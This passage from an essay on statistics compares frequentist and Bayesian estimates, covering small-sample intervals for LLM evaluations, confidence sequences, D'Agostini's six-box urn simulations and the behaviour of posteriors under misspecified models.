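People still use the textbook interval where it works badly, such as in testing language models, where some sets of difficult questions have only 15 or 20 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated such tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, the general result behind the normal approximation). They picked 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results for each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to 95% at every size.

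The design favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from exactly the distribution its prior assumes, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%, while keeping the Bayesian method's uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were now too wide and contained the true rate more than 95% of the time, but this effect faded as the number of questions grew. The researchers also tried fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, which is closer to a frequentist test, and again the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the textbook ones.

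A harder problem arises when the trials are not independent. A reading test may ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong. If each passage has m questions and the correlation between two answers about the same passage is ρ, the variance of the frequency is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

With 20 passages, five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5, the last factor is 3, so the hundred questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues tried several methods on data like these, and only a Bayesian model that included the passages had the right coverage at every sample size. They knew of no ready-made frequentist method for such small samples. This is a practical advantage of the Bayesian approach, but it depends on someone noticing that the questions come in groups.

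When trials depend on one another, a frequency takes longer to settle, but it may still settle. In 1902 the Russian mathematician Pavel Nekrasov claimed that the law of large numbers requires trials to be at least pairwise independent. Andrei Markov, who was feuding with him, looked for a counterexample. According to Seneta, this led Markov in 1906 to construct the first Markov chain, a series in which each result depends on the one before but the averages still converge.

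### Guarantees without a limit

Frequentists can answer the complaint about finite samples by pointing out that many of their results don't involve a limit. Sosa and colleagues list as one advantage of Bayesian inference that it doesn't rely on large-sample approximations, but the exact interval and Hoeffding's inequality don't either. *Bernoulli's Law of Large Numbers* (2013) points out that even the original law of large numbers requires only the probabilities of finite sequences, whereas the stronger version needs an infinite sequence of trials, which mathematicians could not rigorously construct until the twentieth century.

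These guarantees are themselves probabilities, so using them still requires something like Cournot's principle, as Shen argues in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009). But a frequentist who accepts that principle has definite error rates for samples of any size.

A more practical limitation is that the sample size must be fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher computes a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during an experiment and stops if it excludes the value under test. Even if that value is correct, an interval will exclude it in about 19% of experiments. If the checking continues indefinitely, this will eventually happen with probability 1.

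A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, and the probability that *any* of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a particular value of p. Before each trial, the gambler divides the money between success and failure in the proportions given by Laplace's rule. A bet on success pays 1/p times the stake, and a bet on failure pays 1/(1−p) times. After x successes in n trials, the gambler has

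$$\frac{x!\,(n-x)!}{(n+1)!} \cdot \frac{1}{p^x (1-p)^{n-x}}$$

pounds. If p is the true value, these bets are fair, and no way of quitting can raise the gambler's average winnings. A gambler who plans to quit on reaching £20 can therefore get there with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise the average would be more than £1. (The French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939, in a critique of von Mises's collectives.) The confidence sequence leaves out every p against which the gambler has reached £20.

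For example, after eight heads in a row, the gambler betting against a fair coin has £2⁸/9, or about £28, so the interval excludes 50%. The exact interval for a fixed number of tosses excludes it after six. Being able to look at any time makes the intervals wider. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the confidence sequence gives 50% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, while the textbook interval gives plus or minus 1. With Bernoulli's urn, it takes about 14,000 draws to reach his accuracy of 1/50 with a probability of at most one in 1,001 that any interval misses the true proportion. This guarantee is stronger than Bernoulli's and needs little more than half as many draws.

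The gambler follows a Bayesian rule, but the guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. The gambler's money equals the prior probability of p divided by its posterior probability (or the ratio of their densities, if p can take any value). In the six-box game, someone can therefore exclude a box once its probability has fallen from 1/6 to 1/120 or less. The chance of ever excluding the true box this way is at most 5%, even if somebody chose the box deliberately. A bad prior only makes the procedure slower to exclude the wrong boxes.

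Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas adapted the method to draws without replacement in *Confidence Sequences for Sampling Without Replacement* (2020). Such draws are not independent, because each ball changes what is left, and here that speeds things up. If an urn holds N balls, the standard error after n draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

which is zero once the urn is empty. In this case the frequency reaches the true share exactly, after a finite number of draws. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas later extended the betting method from successes and failures to averages of any quantity with known upper and lower bounds. Together with the statistician Philip Stark, they also applied confidence sequences to election audits. The auditors draw paper ballots one at a time, and can stop as soon as the whole interval for the reported winner's share is above one half.

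## What happened when balls were drawn from the boxes

A player in the six-box game has to consider only six possible shares of white balls, whereas an election auditor has to consider every share of the vote from 0 to 100%. D'Agostini simulated the game on a computer, briefly in 1999 and at greater length in 2017, and compared how the frequency of white so far and the Bayesian predictive probability predicted the next draw.

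### A hundred draws from box 1

In the 1999 simulation, D'Agostini's program happened to pick box 1, which has one white ball in five. The part of the program that analysed the draws had no access to this fact. It gave each box a probability of 1/6 and applied Bayes' theorem after every draw. All figures below except the first two columns are percentages:

| Draws | White so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | White next | Frequency |
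|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 73 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 24.6 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 6.2 | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| 10 | 3 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 20 | 6 | 45.8 | 52.2 | 2.0 | <0.1 | 0 | 31 | 30 |
| 30 | 7 | 85.4 | 14.6 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| 50 | 9 | 99.62 | 0.38 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0 | 20.08 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 18 | 99.9985 | 0.0015 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0 | 20.0003 | 18.0 |

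Box 0 has no column because the first white ball ruled it out. The second ball was black, which ruled out box 5. Any of the other four boxes can produce any mixture of colours, so boxes 2, 3 and 4 are still possible after a hundred draws, though the probability of box 4 has fallen to about 10⁻³⁹. D'Agostini thinks assigning such probabilities improves on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which data can only refute a hypothesis or fail to refute it. The draws fail to refute four of the boxes, but a player should not treat those four as equally probable.

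By the end, the predictive probability was within three millionths of the true share of 20%, while the frequency was two percentage points away. But in every row that D'Agostini printed from the third draw to the twentieth, the frequency was closer to 20% than the predictive probability, which started at 50% and had to come down. The predictive probability became more accurate than the frequency between draws 20 and 50, when the evidence separated box 1 from box 2.

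### Frequencies below any possible white share

From draw 50 onwards, every frequency of white in the 1999 table is below 20%, although the first draw had already shown that at least one ball in five is white. This is the contradiction D'Agostini complains of. The lowest frequency is 15%, after 80 draws, when white had been drawn 12 times. (The table prints 17.6% there and 18.8% after 90 draws, but the counts beside them give 15.0% and 16.7%.)

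The record is consistent with what is known about the boxes, since Box 1 produces 18 or fewer white balls in about 36% of runs of a hundred. The conflict arises when someone uses 18% to estimate the share of white balls or to price a bet on the next draw. Suppose a player sells tickets that pay £1 if the next ball is white, and charges 18p because that is the frequency. The true chance is at least 20% in every box that remains, so the player loses at least 2p a ticket on average.

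No weighted average of the possible white shares (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%) can equal 18%, because all of them are higher. The lack of a box with 18% white balls is not a sufficient objection by itself, since no box matches the Bayesian predictions of 31% and 73% either. Those predictions are weighted averages of the possible shares.

This can still happen after any number of draws. With box 1, the probability that at least one white ball has appeared but the frequency of white is below 20% is about 27% after ten draws, 46% after a hundred and 49% after a thousand. It approaches one half because the distribution of the frequency becomes a symmetrical bell curve centred on 20%, and the chance of hitting 20% exactly shrinks. If the draws continue forever, then with probability 1 the frequency falls below 20% infinitely many times.

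When the frequency is below 20%, the average shortfall shrinks from 3.5 percentage points after a hundred draws to 0.3 points after ten thousand. The limit is still exactly 20%, so the long-run definition gives the right probability for this box.

Frequentists accept low frequencies because the frequency is an unbiased estimator, so its average over repeated runs equals the true share, whichever box the balls come from. With box 1, runs below 20% have to balance runs above it. The Bayesian figure is always slightly above 20% once a white ball has appeared, and D'Agostini jokes that only people with a "biased mind" would call this a bias.

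It is reasonable to want an estimate to be unbiased and to stay within the possible range, but sometimes it can't do both. Suppose the game had only boxes 1 to 5. An estimate that never goes below 20% can average 20% for box 1 only if it equals 20% every time. But box 1 can produce every sequence that box 2 can, so the estimate would also be 20% every time for box 2, where an unbiased estimate would average 40%.

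### Why the Bayesian figure settles so quickly

Once boxes 0 and 5 are out, the predictive probability exceeds 20% only because the player still gives some probability to boxes 2, 3 and 4. Box 2 is the last serious rival to box 1. A white ball is twice as probable from box 2 (40% against 20%), so it doubles the odds on box 2. A black ball is only three-quarters as probable from box 2 (60% against 80%), so it multiplies the odds by 3/4. The two boxes begin with equal probabilities, and after x white balls in n draws

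$$\frac{P(\text{box } 2 \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{box } 1 \mid \text{data})} = 2^x \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-x}$$

In five average draws, box 1 produces one white ball and four black ones, which together multiply the odds by 2 × (3/4)⁴, or about 0.63. For a single draw, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

$$0.2 \ln 2 + 0.8 \ln \tfrac{3}{4} \approx -0.0915$$

so the odds typically shrink by a factor of about exp(−0.0915), or 0.913, per draw. They halve every seven or eight draws. The gap between the predictive probability and 20% is roughly a fifth of these odds, so it halves just as often. The standard error of the frequency halves only when the number of draws quadruples.

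Over a long run the difference becomes very large. After the 1,000 draws from box 1 in the 2017 simulation, the frequency was still fluctuating around 20%, as expected with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. D'Agostini estimated that the predictive probability exceeded 20% by only about 10⁻⁴⁰.

An unusually low count of white balls also makes the frequency less accurate but the Bayesian predictive probability more accurate. With 18 white balls in a hundred instead of the expected 20, the frequency is two percentage points too low. The predictive probability's distance from the true value shrinks from 21 millionths to 3 millionths, because every missing white ball is further evidence against box 2. D'Agostini describes this as a kind of "attraction" towards box 1, which grows stronger as the frequency falls below 20%, because the next possible share of white balls is so far away. An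 unusually high count makes both figures less accurate. After 30 white balls in a hundred, the frequency is 30% and the predictive probability is 33%, which is even further from the true 20%. Box 1 produces 30 or more in about 1% of runs.

The word "typically" matters here. The average factor by which a draw from box 1 multiplies the odds on box 2 is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1$$

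Over all possible runs from box 1, the average odds on box 2 stay at 1 however many balls are drawn. In nearly every run the odds fall towards 0, but in a very few they become enormous, because box 1 has produced so many white balls that any sensible player would mistake it for box 2.

### Sixteen black balls in a row

For the 2017 simulation, D'Agostini generated 1,000 draws from each of boxes 0, 1 and 2. Boxes 3, 4 and 5 are their mirror images. He analysed the full sequences, and also divided them into runs of 100 and analysed several of these separately, resetting the probability of each box to 1/6 at the start of each run. To show that he had not searched for striking sequences, he seeded the random number generator with 20160715, the date of the talk that led to the paper.

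Box 0 gives only black balls. After a hundred draws from it, the probability of white on the next draw is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 25 billion. D'Agostini compares this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/102, or about 1%, more than 200 million times too high. He puts the curve's label, "Laplace", in quotation marks because he blames anyone who applies the rule to a game with only six possible proportions of white balls, not Laplace.

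He leaves the frequency out of this comparison because it is always zero and can't appear on a logarithmic scale. But zero is exactly right, so the frequency was more accurate than the Bayesian calculation on every draw from box 0. It would also have been zero if box 1 had begun with a string of black balls, and one of the other runs shows what happens in that case.

The third hundred draws from box 1 opened with 16 black balls. Here is how the figures changed when the seventeenth ball was white:

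| | After 16 black | After the first white |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of box 0 | 97.2% | 0 |
| Probability of box 1 | 2.7% | 98.0% |
| Probability of box 2 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| White next, Bayesian | 0.56% | 20.4% |
| White next, Laplace's rule | 5.6% | 10.5% |
| Frequency | 0 | 5.9% |

D'Agostini admires how quickly the Bayesian calculation recovered. A single ball moved its predictive probability from half a per cent almost to the correct 20%, while the frequency and Laplace's rule stayed below 20% for a long time afterwards. But just before that ball was drawn, the calculation gave the wrong box a probability of 97%, and its prediction was further from 20% than the one from Laplace's rule, even though that rule was misapplied.

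This doesn't mean the calculation was faulty. In 6,000 plays, each box comes up about 1,000 times. All 1,000 plays with box 0 begin with 16 black balls, as do about 28 of those with box 1. After such a start, the box is therefore box 0 about 97% of the time, which matches the calculated probability. The simulation happened to produce one of the exceptions.

The episode also happened only because D'Agostini reset the probabilities after every hundred draws, which discarded the earlier evidence and made box 0 possible again. The 16 black balls followed 11 others at the end of the previous run, making 27 in a row. (The chance of a streak that long somewhere in 1,000 draws from box 1 is nearly 40%.) A player who had followed the sequence from the beginning would already have seen white balls, and would have known throughout the streak that the box was not box 0.

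This run ended with 18 white balls in a hundred, as in 1999, so the posteriors were the same. The exact sequence has a tiny probability with box 1 (about 3 × 10⁻²¹), but as with Appleby's hundred tosses, this doesn't count against box 1, because the probability with box 2 is even smaller (about 4 × 10⁻²⁶). The ratio is about 67,000 to 1. It is the same for the probabilities of drawing 18 white balls in any order (9% for box 1 and about one in 700,000 for box 2), because the number of possible orders cancels out.

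### Giving both sides the list of boxes

D'Agostini explains in the 1999 paper that the frequency does worse because it does not use all the available information, and because it is the answer to a different question, in which there are a great many boxes with shares of white balls spread almost continuously from 0 to 100%. In 2016 he remarked that there is "no miracle in the result" and published a few lines of code that let readers rerun the comparison.

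This explanation is right, but it makes the contest unfair. The Bayesian program knew about the six boxes, and the frequency x/n takes no account of them. To separate the effect of the method from that of the information, one can give the list of boxes to both sides or to neither. After 18 white balls in a hundred draws, the estimates of the white share are:

| | Without the list | With the list |
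|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 18% (frequency) | 20% (maximum likelihood among the six) |
| Bayesian | 18.6% (Laplace's rule) | 20.0003% (average over the boxes) |

The large difference is between the columns, which separate people who know about the boxes from people who don't. A Bayesian who doesn't know about them also gives an estimate below 20%, while a frequentist who does gets the share exactly right.

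The maximum likelihood estimate is easy to work out. If a white ball has appeared, box 0 is impossible. Box 1 then has a higher likelihood than box 2 when 2ˣ(3/4)ⁿ⁻ˣ is below 1, which means

$$\frac{x}{n} < \frac{\ln(4/3)}{\ln(8/3)} \approx 0.293$$

Under this rule, frequencies of 15%, 18% and 23% all give the same answer, 20%. The boundary is slightly below 30%, the halfway point between the two shares, so the estimate in the 1999 simulation was box 2 at draws 10 and 20, when the frequency was exactly 30%. At draw 30 the estimate was box 1, and the scores show that it stayed there. Even if both white balls between draws 30 and 40 had come immediately, the frequency would have risen only to 9/32, or 28%. The frequentist therefore had the exact answer from draw 30 to the end, while the Bayesian figure at draw 30 was still 22.9%.

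In the run that opened with 16 black balls, the maximum likelihood estimate was box 0 until the first white ball, and then box 1, which was correct. The Bayesian's answer also became correct at that draw.

One simulation could be lucky, but the error rates can be calculated exactly. When the balls come from box 1, the chance that maximum likelihood picks a different box is:

| Draws | Chance of the wrong box |
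|---|---|
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.09% |

A box in the middle is harder to identify because it can be mistaken for the box on either side. With box 2, the chance of a wrong answer after 50 draws is about 13%, if the player settles ties by tossing a coin.

### Exponential convergence

Statisticians knew long before D'Agostini's simulations that estimates improve very quickly when the unknown quantity can take only separate values. The English mathematician John Hammersley studied such problems in 1950. His main example was the molecular weight of insulin, which he took to be a whole number. If measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the maximum likelihood estimate is the whole number nearest their average.

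Khan (2003), in *A Note on Hammersley's Inequality for Estimating the Normal Integer Mean*, gives the probability that this estimate is wrong. If σ is the standard deviation of one measurement and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, it is

$$2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)\right)$$

Suppose σ is 1. The average of 25 measurements has a standard error of 0.2, and rounding it gives the wrong whole number about 1.2% of the time. With 100 measurements, the standard error only halves, to 0.1, but the chance of a wrong answer falls below one in a million. An average that is off by 0.3 is a poor measurement but still rounds to the right number.

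Choirat and Seri (2012), in *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models*, extended the theory to any finite list of possible values. They also mention a genetics example that resembles the boxes. In one kind of cross between mice, the chance that a transplanted tumour takes hold is (3/4) raised to the number of genes that control transplantability. If 30 out of 100 transplants take, the best whole-number estimate is four genes, which gives a chance of 31.6%. Reporting 4.2 genes would be the same mistake as reporting a white share of 18%.

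Choirat and Seri show that the chance of picking the wrong value falls exponentially with the number of observations. For boxes 1 and 2, it falls roughly as ρⁿ, where

$$\rho = \min_{0<u<1}\left(0.4^u\, 0.2^{1-u} + 0.6^u\, 0.8^{1-u}\right) \approx 0.9756$$

The two terms stand for white and black, and ρ measures how much the two boxes' probabilities overlap. In the long run, the chance of a wrong answer falls by a factor of ten about every ninety draws. (The theorem requires every hypothesis to allow the same outcomes, which is true of boxes 1 to 4. Boxes 0 and 5 only make things easier, since a single ball of the other colour eliminates them.)

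This is slower than the factor of 0.913 per draw found earlier because 0.9756 describes how fast misleading runs become rare, while 0.913 describes how fast a player becomes sure of box 1 in a typical run. After 1,000 draws, the typical Bayesian gap is about 10⁻⁴⁰, but there is a chance of about one in a trillion that box 1 has produced so many white balls that box 2 looks more probable. The Bayesian would be wrong in exactly the same runs, so 10⁻⁴⁰ is not the risk of a mistake.

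Ostrovsky, Sirota and Zeldin (2014), in *Rate of convergence in the maximum likelihood estimation for partial discrete parameter*, found the same exponential rate when only some of the unknowns are whole numbers. An example is the number of clusters in a data set when the clusters' positions and widths are also unknown. Errors in estimates of smoothly varying quantities normally shrink only as 1/√n. Both rates hold for maximum likelihood, a standard frequentist method, so the exponential rate comes from restricting the unknown to a list of possible values.

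Choirat and Seri also prove that, in the worst case over the possible values, no other rule has a faster exponential rate. A different rule can still do better for one box. For example, a player could name box 1 whenever the frequency is below 35% instead of 29.3%. After 50 draws, this would reduce the chance of error with box 1 from 6% to 0.6% but raise the chance of mistaking box 2 for box 1 from 5% to 24%.

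### D'Agostini's objections to maximum likelihood

D'Agostini mentions maximum likelihood in 1999, but only in a weak form. He associates it with the idea that, after a white ball is drawn, the most believable box is the one with the most white balls, and says a good method must use everything known, not just the latest observation. But maximum likelihood can be applied to the whole record of draws, as the frequentist in this contest does.

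He makes a better objection later, in the 2017 paper, where he says that methods without priors usually contain hidden uniform ones and gives maximum likelihood as an example. Choirat and Seri confirm that the maximum likelihood estimate is the value a Bayesian would find most probable after starting with equal probabilities. So in this game the two sides will always name the same box, except when there is a tie.

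But a frequentist can use the estimate without believing the uniform prior, because the estimate's error rates for box 1 are the same even if somebody chose that box on purpose.

D'Agostini is right that the observed frequency is a poor estimate of the share of white balls in a game like this, but frequentists had a better estimate for this kind of problem by 1950.

### What naming a box leaves out

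The maximum likelihood estimate is a single box and doesn't show how close the others came. After 20 draws in the 1999 simulation, it was box 2. The Bayesian calculation gave boxes 2 and 1 nearly equal probabilities of 52% and 46%. A frequentist can express some of this uncertainty with a confidence interval. After 6 white balls in 20 draws, the exact 95% method keeps boxes 1 and 2 and excludes the rest, but it doesn't show which of the two is more probable, or by how much.

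If the balls were certain to come from box 2, a ticket that pays £1 for white on the next draw would be worth 40p. The Bayesian price is 31p, because box 1 is nearly as probable as box 2 and has half as many white balls. In a long series of games that begin with 6 white balls in 20 draws, the next ball is white 31% of the time, so a player who keeps paying 40p loses about 9p a ticket on average. The difference is greater after a single white ball, when a player who treated the estimate of box 5 as certain would pay £1 for a ticket worth 73p.

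One can also compare the methods by how far their estimates typically are from the true share. The figures below are the square roots of the mean squared errors, in percentage points, over all possible runs from box 1:

| Draws | Frequency | Maximum likelihood among the six | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

With ten draws, picking the likeliest box from the list is no more accurate than using the observed frequency, because a wrong pick is off by at least 20 points. The Bayesian average is no more accurate either. By 50 draws, the Bayesian average is clearly the best of the three methods. By 100, both methods that use the list have about half the error of the frequency and are almost equally accurate.

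Frequentist theory gives a similar result for picking a single value. In *On Some Properties of Hammersley's Estimator of an Integer Mean*, Khan (1973) evaluated Hammersley's rule, which picks the nearest whole number, by two standards. A rule is minimax if its worst-case error is as small as possible, and admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every true value and better for some. Hammersley's rule meets both standards when an answer counts only as right or wrong, but neither when the penalty is the square of the error. So a frequentist who cares about the size of the errors also has reason to use something other than a value picked from the list. The Bayesian average is one option, and as with Laplace's formula, using it doesn't require believing in the prior.

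The remaining difference is the probability of each box. D'Agostini says no comparison is possible, because frequentists forbid the idea of a box having a probability. That claim is too strong for this game, because choosing the box at random gives each box a frequency. In 6,000 plays, about 238 would have exactly 6 white balls in the first 20 draws. Of these, about 124 would come from box 2, 5 from box 3 and 109 from box 1, which gives the 46% for box 1.

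If someone chose the box deliberately, or by an unknown method, those counts would no longer apply. The Bayesian could still give box 1 a probability of 46%, but that figure would depend on a judgement about how the person chose.

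## When the assumed information is wrong

In the simulations, both methods were fast because they used the list of six boxes, and the equal priors were right because someone had picked a box at random. More draws will correct a player's mistake about how the boxes were filled, but not a mistake about which boxes are possible.

### Boxes filled from a bag

Suppose someone has filled the boxes blindly from the large, evenly mixed bag, but the player doesn't know this and still gives each box a prior of 1/6. After each white first ball, the player buys a ticket for 73p that pays out £1 if the next ball is also white. The ticket's expected value is 60p, so the player loses about 13p per ticket on average.

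*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that posterior probabilities are guaranteed to match frequencies over repeated experiments only if the prior matches the process that produced the true values. When the true value is fixed, no spread-out prior matches that process, and some false hypotheses will often get high posterior probabilities. Suppose a box has exactly 30% white balls and a player starts by treating every share as equally probable. After drawing 30 white balls in 100 draws, the player is 98% sure that the share differs from 30% by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is false, though few people would bet on such a small difference.

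The effect of the prior fades as draws accumulate. Here are the predictions for the next ball under both priors, using the draws from D'Agostini's 1999 simulation:

| Draws | White so far | White next, equal priors | White next, bag priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 33.2% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 6 | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 30 | 7 | 22.9% | 25.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 20.08% | 20.15% |
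| 100 | 18 | 20.0003% | 20.0006% |

D'Agostini says that the influence of prior knowledge becomes negligible when there is a great deal of data, and for these boxes we can estimate how much is enough. The bag makes box 2 twice as probable as box 1 at the start, which doubles the odds on box 2 throughout, compared with starting at even odds. Seven or eight draws from box 1 typically halve those odds, so about eight extra draws make up for using the wrong one of these two priors. Even a player who began with odds of a million to one on box 2 would typically need only about 150 extra draws to recover.

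### Cromwell's rule

No number of draws can raise a prior probability of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is also zero. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, therefore proposed adding to the Bayesian rules a requirement that nobody give a probability of zero to anything that logic doesn't exclude. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

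Lindley describes a scientist who is certain that a series of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next digit will be zero. The scientist is coherent and expects with probability 1 that their forecasts will match the frequencies. That expectation doesn't reassure anyone else, because it comes from the same mistaken belief.

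The scientist can solve this problem by allowing any chance of a one, instead of exactly 1/2, but will still miss a strict alternation, like the player who treats the draws as exchangeable. A model in which each result can depend on the previous one can capture alternation but not the repeating pattern 011. Each of these models assigns zero prior probability to possibilities that the next one allows.

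The player in the six-box game also breaks Cromwell's rule, by giving zero probability to every proportion of white except 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. This does no harm as long as the box is one of the six.

### A box with ten balls

Suppose someone has secretly swapped the chosen box for one with ten balls, three of them white. The true share is 30%, but the player still assumes the box is one of the original six. As before, the other four boxes soon become impossible or very improbable, which leaves box 1 with 20% white and box 2 with 40%, both wrong by ten percentage points.

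A white ball still doubles the odds on box 2 against box 1, and a black ball still multiplies them by 3/4. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is now

$$0.3 \ln 2 + 0.7 \ln \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.0066$$

per draw. This is slightly above zero, so the player must eventually favour box 2. But a single draw moves the logarithm up by 0.69 or down by 0.29, with a standard deviation of

$$\ln\tfrac{8}{3} \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.45$$

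After n draws, the total drift is 0.0066n and the typical random swing is 0.45√n, so the drift is smaller than the swing until about 4,700 draws.

After 1,000 draws, the drift is only 6.6 and the typical swing is 14. Odds of 99 to 1 need a logarithm of just 4.6, so most runs end in near certainty, and chance has a large say in which box the player is certain of:

| After 1,000 draws from the ten-ball box | Share of runs |
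|---|---|
| More than 99% sure of box 2 | 57% |
| More than 99% sure of box 1 | 21% |
| Neither | 22% |

Even after 10,000 draws, about 6% of runs leave the player more than 99% sure of box 1. The chance that box 1 is ahead falls to 1% after about 25,000 draws. When the balls really came from box 1, a hundred draws were enough to reduce the chance of picking the wrong box to about 1%.

The frequency of white has no such trouble. Its standard error, √(0.21/n), is down to ten percentage points after 21 draws, and keeps falling. These are the typical errors of the two predictions, in percentage points (again the square roots of the mean squared errors):

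| Draws | Frequency | Bayesian average over the six boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 9.9 |

Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the Bayesian prediction gets worse. While the player is still unsure, the average of 20% and 40% can be close to the true 30%. With more draws, the player becomes convinced of one box or the other, and the prediction moves toward 20% or 40%. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives the general rule that, for models with a fixed, finite number of unknowns, the influence of a poor prior shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a wrong model.

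A frequentist who trusts the list does no better. The maximum likelihood estimate among the six boxes is box 1 when the observed frequency is below 29.3% and box 2 when it is somewhat above. After 1,000 draws, the estimate is box 2 in about 67% of runs and box 1 in the other 33%, and it is off by ten percentage points in either case.

### The closest available model

The player ends up at 40% rather than 20% because of how Bayes' theorem measures closeness. Statisticians call the measure Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true chance of white is p and a model gives q, it is

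$$D(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is how far the log-likelihood falls, on average per draw, below its value under the true chance. If the true share is 30%, the shortfall is 0.0216 for box 2 and 0.0282 for box 1, and the difference between them is the drift of 0.0066.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a fixed set of values even if the model is wrong. If the set contains more than one value, the posterior may never settle down within it. This would happen if the swapped box had about 29.3% white balls, because boxes 1 and 2 would then be equally close to it. The odds between them would swing back and forth forever, in growing swings. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*,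 showed that under further conditions, much more flexible models also lead to the closest available distributions. Choirat and Seri also allow for wrong models, and their maximum likelihood estimate converges to the closest value on the list.

A player may become certain of a worse value before settling on the closest available one. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this with a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%. Although the two are equally wrong, one of them has a posterior above 99% in 73% of runs after 1,000 tosses, and in more than 99% of runs after a million.

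They then replaced 40% with 42%, which is closer to the truth than 60%. After 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis still had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of runs. Yang and Zhu write that the method may become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This doesn't happen when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%, where the posterior quickly favours 42%.

Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains a problem in evolutionary biology. Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer the family trees of species from DNA, and most of the posterior probabilities they get are so close to 100% that many papers print only the exceptions. Yet different models of how DNA changes can give near certainty to conflicting trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports similar behaviour in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability goes to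 one model although the models fit about equally well by other measures.

A worse failure can occur when there are many models to choose from. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which the best prediction was a flat line. About half the points lay exactly on the line and the rest scattered around it, but the models assumed equal scatter everywhere. The flat line was among the models and was the closest to the truth, but as the amount of data grew, the posterior moved towards more and more complicated models that predicted badly. Several standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model also had serious problems with these data. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same trouble.

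The danger can arise, for example, when a model allows a coin's chance of heads to be only 20% or 80%. It disappears if the model also allows every value in between. In general, a safe model has to include every mixture of the distributions it already contains. This is easy for a single proportion, since a mixture of 20% and 40% is another proportion, but it is impractical for the lines and curves.

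### Leaving room for other shares

A Bayesian can apply this remedy to the ten-ball box by giving the six boxes less than all of the prior probability. Suppose a player divides 90% equally among the six boxes and spreads the other 10% evenly over all shares from 0 to 100%. Under the second part, the probability of a particular sequence with x white balls in n draws is

$$\int_0^1 p^x(1-p)^{n-x}\,dp = \frac{x!\,(n-x)!}{(n+1)!}$$

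Under the first part, it is the average of the six likelihoods. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the box is not one of the six. The table shows this for runs in which the frequency of white equals the true share:

| Draws | Ten-ball box, 30% white | Box 1, 20% white |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 76% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 96% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9999% | 2.1% |

With the ten-ball box, the player has practically abandoned the list by a thousand draws and predicts 30.04% for the next ball. This is possible because the prior reserved a little probability for values outside the list. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a more general class of problems, that the posterior's concentration on the closest value in a wrong model is fragile and can disappear once the prior leaves some weight on larger errors in the model. For the continuous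 part, Berk (1970) found in *Consistency a Posteriori* that models of a common type, which includes this one, behave well under mild assumptions even when they are wrong.

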